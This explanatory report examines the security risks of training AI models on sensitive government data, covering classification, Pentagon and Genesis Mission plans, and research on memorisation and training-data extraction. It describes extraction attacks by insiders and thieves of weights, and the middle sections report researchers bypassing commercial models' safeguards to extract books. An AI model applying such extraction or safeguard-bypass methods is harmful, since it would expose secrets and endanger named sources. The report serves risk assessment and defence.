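# Training AI models on sensitive government data: security risks, gaps in assurance and testing

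## What government data would AI models be trained on, and who is training them?

Training an AI model on sensitive government data means using that data to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a question into an answer. Sensitive data is any data the government may not release freely. In the United States, it ranges from veterans' medical files to intelligence reports that only a handful of officials may open. Federal agencies already let commercial models read some of this material, including classified documents. German reported in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude reached the Defense Department's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Amazon Web Services.

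Training a model on a document changes the model, while having it read the document does not. Two federal programmes are moving towards training models on government data. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to train scientific models on federal research data, and in March 2026 news emerged of a Pentagon plan to let AI companies train versions of their models on classified data. A model can memorise facts from its training data and repeat them to people who should not have them. Training also gives foreign intelligence services new things to steal or tamper with: the assembled data, the commercial model that an agency starts from, the training computers and the finished weights.

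On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order uses the existing legal definition of AI for the new term, so the term covers the same systems (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, agencies need not revise older regulations, contracts or grants. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still using "AI" in December.

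### The kinds of data

Personal records are the most familiar kind, such as tax returns, benefit claims, and medical and personnel files. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits what agencies may do with them. Statistical agencies such as the Census Bureau work under stricter limits. They promise people and firms to use their survey answers only for statistics, and a 2018 law on statistical confidentiality makes it a crime for staff to disclose those answers in identifiable form.

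Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is a broad category of unclassified information that law or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. It includes law-enforcement files, information about the weak points of dams and power grids, and much of what defence contractors produce. A 2010 executive order created a single system for CUI to replace agencies' own labels, the best known of which was "For Official Use Only".

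Export-controlled technical data, such as the drawings for a jet engine, is often unclassified too. The law restricts who may receive it, and showing it to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. A model that reproduced such drawings for a foreign researcher at an American laboratory could therefore put the laboratory in breach. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is restricted from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it. In principle, a model's answer could be restricted even if no document in its training data was.

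Officials classify documents as confidential, secret or top secret according to whether their disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. Intelligence agencies also keep information about their most sensitive sources and methods in compartments, each with its own access list.

Classification markings are less reliable than the scheme suggests. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg complained in a memo of 5 October 2026 that the Pentagon's outdated procedures produce incorrect classifications and trap vital data. The Air Force had already acknowledged high error rates, frequent overclassification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. To address these problems, Feinberg plans to pilot AI-aided classification tools, with a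 first deployment due within 180 days. Until such tools work, anyone who uses the markings to select training data will reproduce their errors in the training set.

### Need to know and the Impact Levels

To see classified information, a person must have a clearance at its level and also need that particular information for their work. Agencies call the second requirement need to know. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now heads the data company Unstructured, gave German the example of an analyst who covers Iraq, who should not see reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology, whatever their clearance. The rule limits what any one careless or disloyal employee can give away.

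The Pentagon grades its cloud systems on a separate scale of Impact Levels, which are security classes applied by its network operator, the Defense Information Systems Agency (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*). Level 2 covers public and low-risk information, and Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information (CUI). Level 5 is the highest authorisation for sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Level 6 covers secret data. *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) describes Level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

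An Impact Level determines which data a system may hold. Permissions on the files themselves control which users may open them, so two analysts logged in to the same Impact Level 6 network can see quite different documents. This arrangement works because the documents stay separate, but training a model on them blends their contents.

### Three ways a model meets data

Training from scratch begins with random weights. A computer feeds the model a passage of text, measures how badly the model predicted each next word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better:

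new weights = old weights − η × ∇L

Here L is the prediction error, ∇L is the slope of that error with respect to each weight, and η is a small step size. Repeating this update over trillions of words produces a general model, called a base model. Only a few companies can afford to do this for the largest models.

Fine-tuning applies the same rule but starts from a trained base model and uses a much smaller, specialised dataset. An agency that fine-tuned a commercial chatbot on ten years of intelligence reports would get a model that kept its general abilities and also learned the vocabulary, formats and many of the facts in those reports. Engineers sometimes freeze the base model and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, so the sensitive data changes only the adapter.

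Retrieval does not change the model's weights. Software splits an agency's documents into passages, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the lists in a searchable library. When an analyst asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning and sends them with the question to the model, which answers from those passages. German describes government systems that delete the question and the answer when the session ends. In those systems, neither the Iraq analyst's library nor the model's training data contains documents on China, so the model has no information with which to answer a question about Chinese weapons.

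Security depends on when an agency can still refuse access to a document. With retrieval, the agency can check an analyst's permissions before a document reaches the model, and it can withdraw the document later. After training, it can do neither, because each document has slightly changed an enormous number of weights that the other documents have also changed. In some cases, the model has stored a passage closely enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation.

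An agency that uses a model only for retrieval may still end up supplying training data, because a vendor that keeps its customers' questions and uploads may train its next model on them. German notes this risk for ordinary commercial services. To prevent it, the agency has to prohibit such training by contract or run the model where the vendor cannot reach the records.

### What agencies use today

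GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's main AI service for unclassified work. The portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and is meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on 31 August 2026, and Vincent reports that all three have cleared Impact Level 5. For ChatGPT, this took months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Staff use it for planning, policy, logistics and administrative paperwork.

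Some descriptions of these products, including Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, call them "government-tuned" or "military-tuned". These terms do not make clear whether anyone changed the models' weights. They could refer to fine-tuning on unclassified documents, or only to standing instructions and different filters.

For its classified networks, the department announced agreements on 1 May 2026 with eight companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, the NVIDIA-backed start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI. The War Department's official release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, commits them to deploying their products at Impact Levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use". (Trump restyled the department as the Department of War in 2025, but only Congress can change its legal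 name.) Breaking Defense reported that some of the companies were still settling their contracts that day and that the announcement gave no date for the models' arrival.

Several of the eight companies on the list mainly supply computing. Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the department's technology programmes, said that the list also brings in open-source suppliers, a new effort for the department. When a developer publishes its model's weights, an agency can copy them into its own closed network and fine-tune the model there without giving any company employee access to the data. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025, archived by AGORA) similarly argues for open models partly on the grounds that many governments hold sensitive data that they cannot send to the vendors of closed ones.

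Little is public about the terms. Biddle (2026), *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The pages relate to July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototypes that later became the basis of the tools on classified networks. Only one contract in the set, OpenAI's, covers a classified deployment. On 6 July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the defence secretary for the full language of the eight May agreements (Warren, 2026, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*). Her letter also has ten questions, mostly about surveillance, autonomous weapons and the choice of vendors. None is directly about whether the companies may train on the department's data, though the contract language might settle this.

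Anthropic is missing from the list because it insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused the terms and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the two are still in court. By September, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors, Michael told reporters, including Vincent. According to La Nación's *Es oficial*, the Pentagon told the BBC in October that it would not use Anthropic's tools, more than seven months after the order to drop them. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology took the delay as a sign that such models are not plug-and-play. The Pentagon had used these models only to read classified data. If it had fine-tuned Claude on that data, it would also have had to repeat the training on a rival's base model and account for every copy of the old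 weights.

### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

MIT Technology Review made the plan public in March 2026, citing a US defence official. According to The Decoder's summary, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the Pentagon wants to set up secure environments in data centres already approved to host classified work. Each environment would hold a copy of a company's model and the classified data. The government would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance.

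The Defense Department's reported plan would be the first known case of large language model developers training on classified material. Earlier, similar contracts covered older image-recognition models and data that anyone could buy. In March, OpenAI and xAI were the likely participants because both had recently signed agreements with the department, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. The May agreements later added other possible participants.

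The department intends to begin with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well trained models perform. This is a sensible place to start, and it can show whether training makes a model more accurate. But it would reveal little about leakage unless testers planted test information in the data and then tried to extract it from the model.

Supporters expect better answers on specialised tasks. According to Engadget, a model trained on classified records could respond more accurately and in more detail when a situation resembled a past one that never became public. Training could also improve a model's skills. Base models learn mostly from public text and images, which include very little intelligence reporting or military sensor data. Retrieval can give a model a report, but it is a poor way to teach the model to interpret a kind of radar image that was almost absent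 from its training data. Neither the department nor the companies have published measurements of how large the gain would be, so the case for now relies on an analogy with commercial fine-tuning, where specialised training often helps.

Experts worry mainly about leaks inside the department. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that the information was unlikely to reach the public, since the trained copies would serve only the military. But if many parts of the department shared one model, staff without the right clearance could extract information that other staff had put in. Raymond told German that when every analyst's AI assistant has learned all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window." In his example, an Iraq analyst could ask for the real names of human sources in Asia.

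Closed networks do not prevent this, because the person asking is already on the network. An analyst could ask an innocent question and receive an answer that draws on a compartment they did not know existed. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls the choice of how much data to give a model a Catch-22: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." She adds that a model given too little cannot do its job.

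It is not publicly known whether training on classified data has begun. In its account of the October memo, ExecutiveGov listed the Pentagon's recent AI steps: a January strategy, the May agreements, the new chat tools, and a search for software that tracks missile threats using classified reports. The list does not include training. That omission is weak evidence either way, since the department could start such work without announcing it and has not disclosed most of its contract terms.

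### Federal research data and the Genesis Mission

The civilian effort has more developed plans and is much more open about its aims. The AI Action Plan treats high-quality data as a national strategic asset and calls on the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department to set up "secure compute environments" for AI work on restricted federal data. Researchers would bring their models to the data and work under controlled access, so the data would not have to leave. The plan also proposes an online portal to such projects through the National Secure Data Service, a National Science Foundation demonstration project for sharing confidential data. The Data Foundation, a group that welcomed the plan, describes the service as privacy-preserving infrastructure that the government can already build on.

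The plan, as reproduced in AGORA, predicts that AI for military and intelligence work will use some of the government's most sensitive data. It calls for data centres that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set the technical standards for these centres.

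Congress's July 2025 budget law gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare the national laboratories' scientific data for AI, start building models on it, and offer those models to researchers through an "American science cloud", a network of government, university and company computing.

President Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), directed the Energy Secretary to build a platform that would train scientific foundation models on federal scientific datasets, described as "the world's largest collection of such datasets". These are base models for a field such as materials or biology. They learn more from measurements and simulations than from prose, so laboratories may well train some from scratch. The platform would also run AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to test hypotheses and automate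 research. The order set a target of 270 days, which fell in August 2026, for showing a first working version on at least one scientific problem.

The Energy Department's stated aim for the Genesis Mission is to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade" (McKenzie, 2025), and members of the administration have compared the mission in scale to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) presents it as a way to unite the country's scientists, supercomputers and data in one cooperative system. The argument for training AI on government data is stronger here than in the military case because much of the data is already digital, much of it is not secret, and AI has made real discoveries in several of the fields concerned.

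Some of this data is sensitive. The order's priority fields include nuclear fission and fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, where export controls and nuclear secrecy apply, and the data may include companies' proprietary results. The order therefore requires the platform to meet the applicable classification, supply-chain and cybersecurity standards. Outside partners must follow "uniform and stringent" rules for access to data, models and computers, including classification, privacy and export-control requirements, and the Energy Secretary must set up procedures for vetting users.

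These conditions cover who gets access. The order does not require anyone to check what a finished model will reveal about its training data, yet it directs the Energy Secretary to draw up standard agreements for sharing models with partners outside the government. A laboratory could follow every access rule, keep a restricted dataset on its own machines, and still share some of that data with a partner through the model's weights.

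## What does a model retain of its training data, and who can extract it?

A trained model consists of weights, often billions of them, not documents that anyone could open or search. Most of what the weights encode is general, such as grammar, common facts and the usual layout of a report. But they also encode some training passages precisely enough for the model to reproduce them word for word.

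Models can memorize passages because training adjusts their weights to predict the next word. General patterns are enough to predict many words, since a date nearly always follows "the patient was discharged on", but no general pattern predicts the digits of one person's phone number. Training can reduce the error on those digits only by tying them to the words around them, and if enough training steps do this, the weights end up storing the number. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that researchers do not fully understand why models memorize some passages and not others.

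Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

P(passage | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Because these probabilities multiply, a model that gave each of 50 tokens a 90% chance would produce the exact passage only about 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues found that one early version of Meta's Llama model had a 35% chance of correctly producing the next 50 tokens of a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, which is too high to be explained by the model's general command of English.

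### Memorisation, extraction and membership

A model has memorised a piece of training data if its weights store that piece in some form. Someone extracts memorised text by prompting the model and getting the text back in its output. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, insists on the difference between memorisation and extraction because a model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know only whether the training data included it.

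To show that a model has memorised a passage, researchers have to rule out good guessing, so by convention they count only matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared shorter matches with 50-token ones using OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They gave it the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the passages it had never seen, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been guesswork. At 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

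This convention works poorly for government secrets. The most damaging item in an intelligence report may be a name, which is only a few tokens long. If a model completes "our source in the ministry is" with the right name, it may have memorised the name or produced a common one by chance. The match wouldn't prove memorisation, but a security officer would have to treat it as a leak, because a hostile reader could act on the name either way.

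### From scattered passages to whole books

Carlini and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) that outsiders could extract training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They inspected 1,800 of its outputs and confirmed 604 as memorised training text, some of which contained names, phone numbers and email addresses. Their follow-up, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), found that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Nasr and colleagues reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) that they spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT, a commercial product, and recovered more than 10,000 passages of training data.

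An average such as GPT-J's 1% is a poor guide to how much a model retains of any particular document. In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. At short intervals through each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least one in 1,000.

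Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, the worst case, had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the collection, but nearly all of Orwell's *1984* and of the first Harry Potter novel. Starting from the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D", it generated an almost exact copy of the 304-page Harry Potter book. The researchers could extract less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel, from the same model. When they ran the test on books published after the models' training ended, they found almost nothing except copyright notices and well-known quotations, which suggests that the method was detecting memorisation.

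Companies add filters and training to commercial models to prevent such copying. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract thirteen books from four of these models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. They recovered only 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. The main part of the run cost about $120 for Claude and $2.44 for Gemini. Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request, while Claude and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Most attempts on the other books recovered 10% or less, and the settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies.

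Famous novels are an extreme case because the web is full of copies and quotations, but government files also contain repeated information. A finding from one intelligence cable may reappear in a daily summary, a country assessment and a minister's briefing, and a veteran's name appears in every letter in their file.

### Repetition, size and context

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured the effect of repetition. They fine-tuned four small models, with one to two billion weights each, on 75,000 ordinary examples and 800 planted email addresses and phone numbers. Each planted item appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. They then gave each model the text that had preceded an item and counted how often the model produced the item.

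In one version of the experiment, which used the same 50 items throughout, Google's Gemma-2-2B reproduced none of them after one appearance, 36% after five, 90% after ten and 98% after fifty. In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-1B reached 64% at ten appearances. Gemma-3-1B stayed near zero at ten but reached 62% at fifty. An agency therefore cannot establish a safe number of repetitions on one model and rely on it for another.

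Noor and colleagues made three passes over their training data, so their models processed a passage three times even if it appeared in the data only once. Developers often train a base model on its data only once, but they tend to make repeated passes over fine-tuning datasets, which are small.

Larger models memorise more. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) tested the Pythia family of models on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron that were in the models' training data. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of an email and took its most likely continuation. The model with 1 billion weights reproduced the next 50 tokens for 0.76% of the emails, the one with 2.8 billion for 1.3%, and the one with 12 billion for 3.07%.

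Longer prompts also extract more training data. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B when they prompted it with 50 tokens of the novel at a time, and nearly 80% when they used 800 tokens. Anyone who already holds most of a document can use it to write longer prompts. A redacted report, for example, contains the exact words before each blacked-out name.

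### Models fine-tuned on hospital records

Hospital records resemble an agency's files more closely than novels or planted phone numbers do. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned several models to draft follow-up plans from 26,306 discharge summaries written at a Munich hospital. People's names appeared in the records the models read but were irrelevant to the plans, so the task did not require the models to learn names.

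Several of the models learned names anyway. The researchers prompted Llama 3.2 3B with text that came just before a name and counted the answers that matched any name in the dataset. There were 4,803 matches after fine-tuning and 945 before it. The original model had not yet been trained on these private records, so its 945 matches were presumably guesses at common German names, and a match alone does not show that a model memorized a name. Among the other six models, the count roughly tripled for two and fell for another two.

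Matches to the right record were much rarer. The fine-tuned model named the correct person six times, the same as the original. When given the first letter of the name as a hint, the original was correct 40 times and the fine-tuned model 57 times. For Gemma-3-12B, a larger model, correct answers without the hint fell from 51 to 40 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on these records made some models much more likely to produce names from the files, but it did far less to link names to the right files, adding at most seven correct answers for any model without the hint. Revealing a name alone can still do damage if the name is unusual and being in the files is itself sensitive.

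Repetition mattered less in the hospital models than in Noor and colleagues' models. The number of times a name occurred explained under 24% of the variation in how often the researchers extracted it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the team made the training steps about ten times larger. The results may differ because Noor and colleagues trained their models to output personal details, while the hospital models had to output medical plans. If so, training a model to write intelligence reports that include names would be riskier for an agency than training it to sort such reports.

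Fine-tuning can also bring out text that a model memorised in earlier training. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce as much as 85–90% of a copyrighted book that was not in the fine-tuning data. Cooper rejects that figure because the researchers counted matches of only five words and used prompts with detailed summaries of the passages they sought. But Cooper accepts that the effect exists and points to earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles. One agency could therefore fine-tune a shared model on harmless data and make another agency's secrets easier to extract.

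### A casual user, a patient insider and a thief

Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A secret that rarely appears will probably come out if someone asks often enough. Let p be the probability that one answer contains it. All of n independent answers will miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one reveals it is

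1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a secret appears in one answer in 1,000, then 1,000 independent attempts reveal it with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. An attacker needs 693 attempts for a 50% chance and 2,995 for a 95% chance. Hayes and colleagues base their measure of extraction on this formula.

| Chance that one answer reveals the secret | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
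| 1 in 10 | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The formula holds only if the attempts are independent and the prompt can elicit the secret. If the software always picks the most likely token, repeating the prompt produces the same answer.

A casual user who asks a few questions will see only what the model outputs readily. In the Enron test, almost none of the emails could be extracted with near certainty in fewer than ten attempts. But 1,000 employees who each ask once have the same overall chance of seeing a secret as one person who asks 1,000 times. If the secret appears in one answer in 1,000, more likely than not at least one of them will see it, without looking for it and perhaps without recognising it.

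An insider with unlimited queries can automate repeated attempts to extract the data. Hayes and colleagues calculated that repeated attempts could eventually recover 9% of the Enron emails from the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, about seven times as many as a single attempt that takes the model's most likely answer. For the version with 12 billion weights, repeated attempts could recover 16%. An insider also knows how the agency writes its reports and may have redacted or partial copies to use as prompts.

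Recognising the secret is harder. If a model gives the right name once in 1,000 answers and various wrong names in the rest, an attacker cannot identify the right one by frequency alone. Hayes and colleagues point out that attackers can check many kinds of secret by other means, such as dialling a phone number. A foreign intelligence service could compare names with travel records or staff lists. Limiting the number of queries helps to prevent this because it keeps the attacker's list of candidates short.

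A thief who has copied the weights faces no such limits, and no logs or filters. The thief can also compute the model's exact probability for any chosen text in a single pass, without waiting for the model to generate it. This matters because models memorise far more than they are likely to output. In their 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was in passages that 100,000 queries would reproduce verbatim with 95% certainty. At 1,000 queries a second, sampling the least likely of the memorised passages would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

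The thief needs a guess to test before computing a probability. Suppose a foreign service knows that 500 of its officials had access to a document that reached the CIA. It could put each name into the same sentence about the source and rank the names by the probability the stolen model assigns to each version. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini et al., 2019) used this kind of ranking to measure how well models had memorised planted secrets. The right name might not rank first, but cutting the list from 500 suspects to 20 would still help investigators a good deal.

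A thief who has no list of guesses can search for the most likely continuations instead of sampling at random. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes such a search, which takes much less computation than repeated sampling. Cooper and colleagues note that such methods can extract some low-probability passages with about as much computation as 20 samples. An agency that judges its risk by the number of queries an attacker would need may therefore badly misjudge what a thief could recover.

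### Detecting whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference, which tests whether a document was in a model's training data, reveals less than extraction, but the result can still be sensitive. If a foreign government could confirm that one of its secret memos was in an American intelligence model's training data, it would know that the memo had leaked.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran the largest test of such attacks up to that time. They trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, on different random subsets of a large collection of web text. For any record, they could then check whether the target model's prediction error was more typical of models that had trained on it or of models that had not.

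The attack's score is how often it ranked a record from the training data above one from outside it, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect attack. After one pass over a training set of the usual size, the score stayed below 0.7 for every model. More passes made the attack stronger. For one small model, the score was 0.62 after a single pass over the full dataset and 0.74 after two passes over half of it. For another model, it rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten. A foreign intelligence service would struggle to repeat the attack on a classified model, because it would have to train many similar models on similar data.

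Successful membership inference did not lead to successful extraction. Of the 1,000 records that the attack rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were there, but the researchers could not extract any of them with meaningful probability. Even the easiest one to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts to recover with 90% confidence.

Noor and colleagues found a similar gap in fine-tuned models. In some of their set-ups, a membership test scored above 0.96. When they used the same test to predict which of the planted items they could extract, it scored 0.54, little better than chance. An agency can conclude from a strong membership signal that its records have affected the model, but not which of them a user could extract.

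### When one name is enough

Most records in a large dataset appear only once or a few times, and the researchers in these experiments could extract very few of these. This is the best evidence that training on sensitive data need not be reckless. It also explains why vendors can truthfully call memorisation rare.

However, even a low extraction rate can expose many items in a large dataset. When Noor and colleagues allowed ten random attempts per item, Gemma-3-1B reproduced about 0.2% of the items that had appeared only once or twice in the training data. At that rate, a model trained on 100,000 names would reproduce about 200 of them. This estimate is rough because it rests on a handful of recovered items from a small model.

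It is unclear whether the models agencies use would memorise more or less than Gemma-3-1B. They are much larger, and larger models generally memorise more. But Szep and colleagues found that fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number of names they could extract from models with 8 to 12 billion weights. Agencies can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data, or by using differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any one record.

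The harm from a leak varies far more than the extraction rate does. A paragraph from a maintenance manual may be of no use to an adversary, while the name of one human source can get that person killed. Hayes and colleagues therefore decline to set a single acceptable level of extraction and argue that it should depend on the type of information. An average extraction rate is close to useless for judging whether the names of sources are safe, because the agency needs to know whether anyone can extract those particular names. If it cannot find out, leaving them out of the training data is safest, though the model will then be less useful to the analysts who handle sources.

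### Conclusions that no single record contains

A model can also reveal a secret that appears nowhere in its training data. Suppose an agency trains a model on three unclassified records: an order of Arctic clothing for a particular unit, a charter booking to northern Norway, and a notice cancelling the unit's leave in January. No single record reveals an operation, but the model might combine them and answer correctly if someone asks where the unit will be in January.

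Security officials knew long before language models existed that unclassified items can together reveal something that none reveals alone. The 2009 executive order on classified information let them classify such compilations. Officials can apply that rule to a report or a database, whose contents are fixed, but a trained model can combine the records it was trained on in as many ways as users can think of questions. Nobody can review all those combinations in advance.

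Researchers have measured inference about sensitive attributes much less than verbatim recall. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list it among the privacy risks of language models, alongside memorisation and membership inference. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites work by Lukas and colleagues in which attackers recovered private attributes by asking indirect questions that exploited associations the model had learned. Better reasoning should make the problem worse, since a more capable model can connect records that a weaker one would not.

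The usual tests for extraction would miss the Norwegian example because they compare a model's output with its training data, which contains no sentence matching the answer. A better test would put the same question to the base model, which was not trained on the agency's records. If only the model trained on those records answered correctly, the answer probably came from them. Removing the answer would be difficult because a filter for classified documents would have let all three records through, since they were properly marked as unclassified. Deleting one record might still leave enough in the other two for the model to reach the same conclusion.

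## Can one trained model respect different clearances?

A classified file system checks a document's label whenever someone tries to open it, and can refuse a reader whose clearance is too low without interpreting the text. A trained model has no comparable point for a check, because its weights carry no labels and every question runs the whole network, including whatever it learned from documents the user is not cleared to see.

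Engineers cannot simply find the weights that hold a secret and lock them. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains that knowledge is spread across a network and tangled up with its general abilities, so removing one group's knowledge would damage the rest. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) gives government clearance levels as its first example of access controls that a model trained on everyone's data can break.

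### No reading up, no writing down

The US Air Force faced an earlier form of this problem in the 1970s, when it wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a non-profit research company, answered with two rules. A program may read only information at or below its own level ("no reading up"), and it may write only to places at or above that level ("no writing down"). The second rule is needed because a program that has read a top secret file could otherwise copy it into an unclassified one, whether through a bug or through sabotage. *Provably Secure Networks* (2017) works with a simplified version, in which information may flow from a sender to a receiver only if

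level(sender) ≤ level(receiver)

A label can combine a level with a set of compartments. One label ranks at or above another only if its level is at least as high and its set includes all of the other's compartments. Neither "top secret, Iraq" nor "top secret, China" ranks at or above the other, so no information may flow between them. Information from either may flow into "top secret, Iraq and China".

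Some other formal security models protect data against tampering instead of disclosure. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants that handle regulated data, uses Bell–LaPadula because disclosure is the main danger in that setting. Disclosure is also the main danger when training on government secrets.

Training uses every document in the dataset to set the model's weights. Under Bell–LaPadula, the weights must therefore take the highest level and every compartment in the training data. Suppose an agency trains a model on 9,999 unclassified maintenance manuals and one top secret report from the Iraq compartment. The whole model is then "top secret, Iraq". Because nobody can tell from an answer which documents influenced it, every answer gets the same label, even one about changing the oil in a truck, until an authorized person reviews it.

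*LLM Censorship* (2023) likewise gives each model a single security level, which determines both what the model may use and who may use it. The rules as presented guard against tampering, so they are the reverse of Bell–LaPadula's, but the paper notes that they can be adapted to protect confidentiality.

Even this label can be too low if a model combines unclassified records into a classified conclusion, as in the Norwegian example. According to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024), the Pentagon's task force on generative AI was writing a classification guide for large language models and supporting a second one for the wider government.

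A March 2026 notice on AI from ISOO, the National Archives office that oversees the classification system, mentions neither guide (ISOO, 2026). It applies the existing rules on classified and controlled unclassified information to AI systems, and bars staff from entering either kind of information into systems not approved for it. It does not explain how to classify a model's weights or its answers, so agencies have to work that out from general principles.

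### One model for each set of permissions

The simplest design that obeys Bell–LaPadula is a separate model for each group of users. This would be manageable if access depended only on clearance level, because the levels are ordered. An agency could train four models, one each for unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret users, each on all the data at or below its level.

Access to one compartment does not grant access to another. In an agency with three compartments, covering Iraq, China and Russia, analysts could hold any of seven combinations of access: one compartment (three ways), two (three ways), or all three. Only analysts with access to all three could use a single model trained on everything. To give every analyst a model trained on exactly the compartments they can access, the agency needs seven models, or 2ⁿ − 1 for n compartments.

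| Compartments | Possible combinations of access | Models containing any one compartment's data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 31 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 512 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 524,288 |

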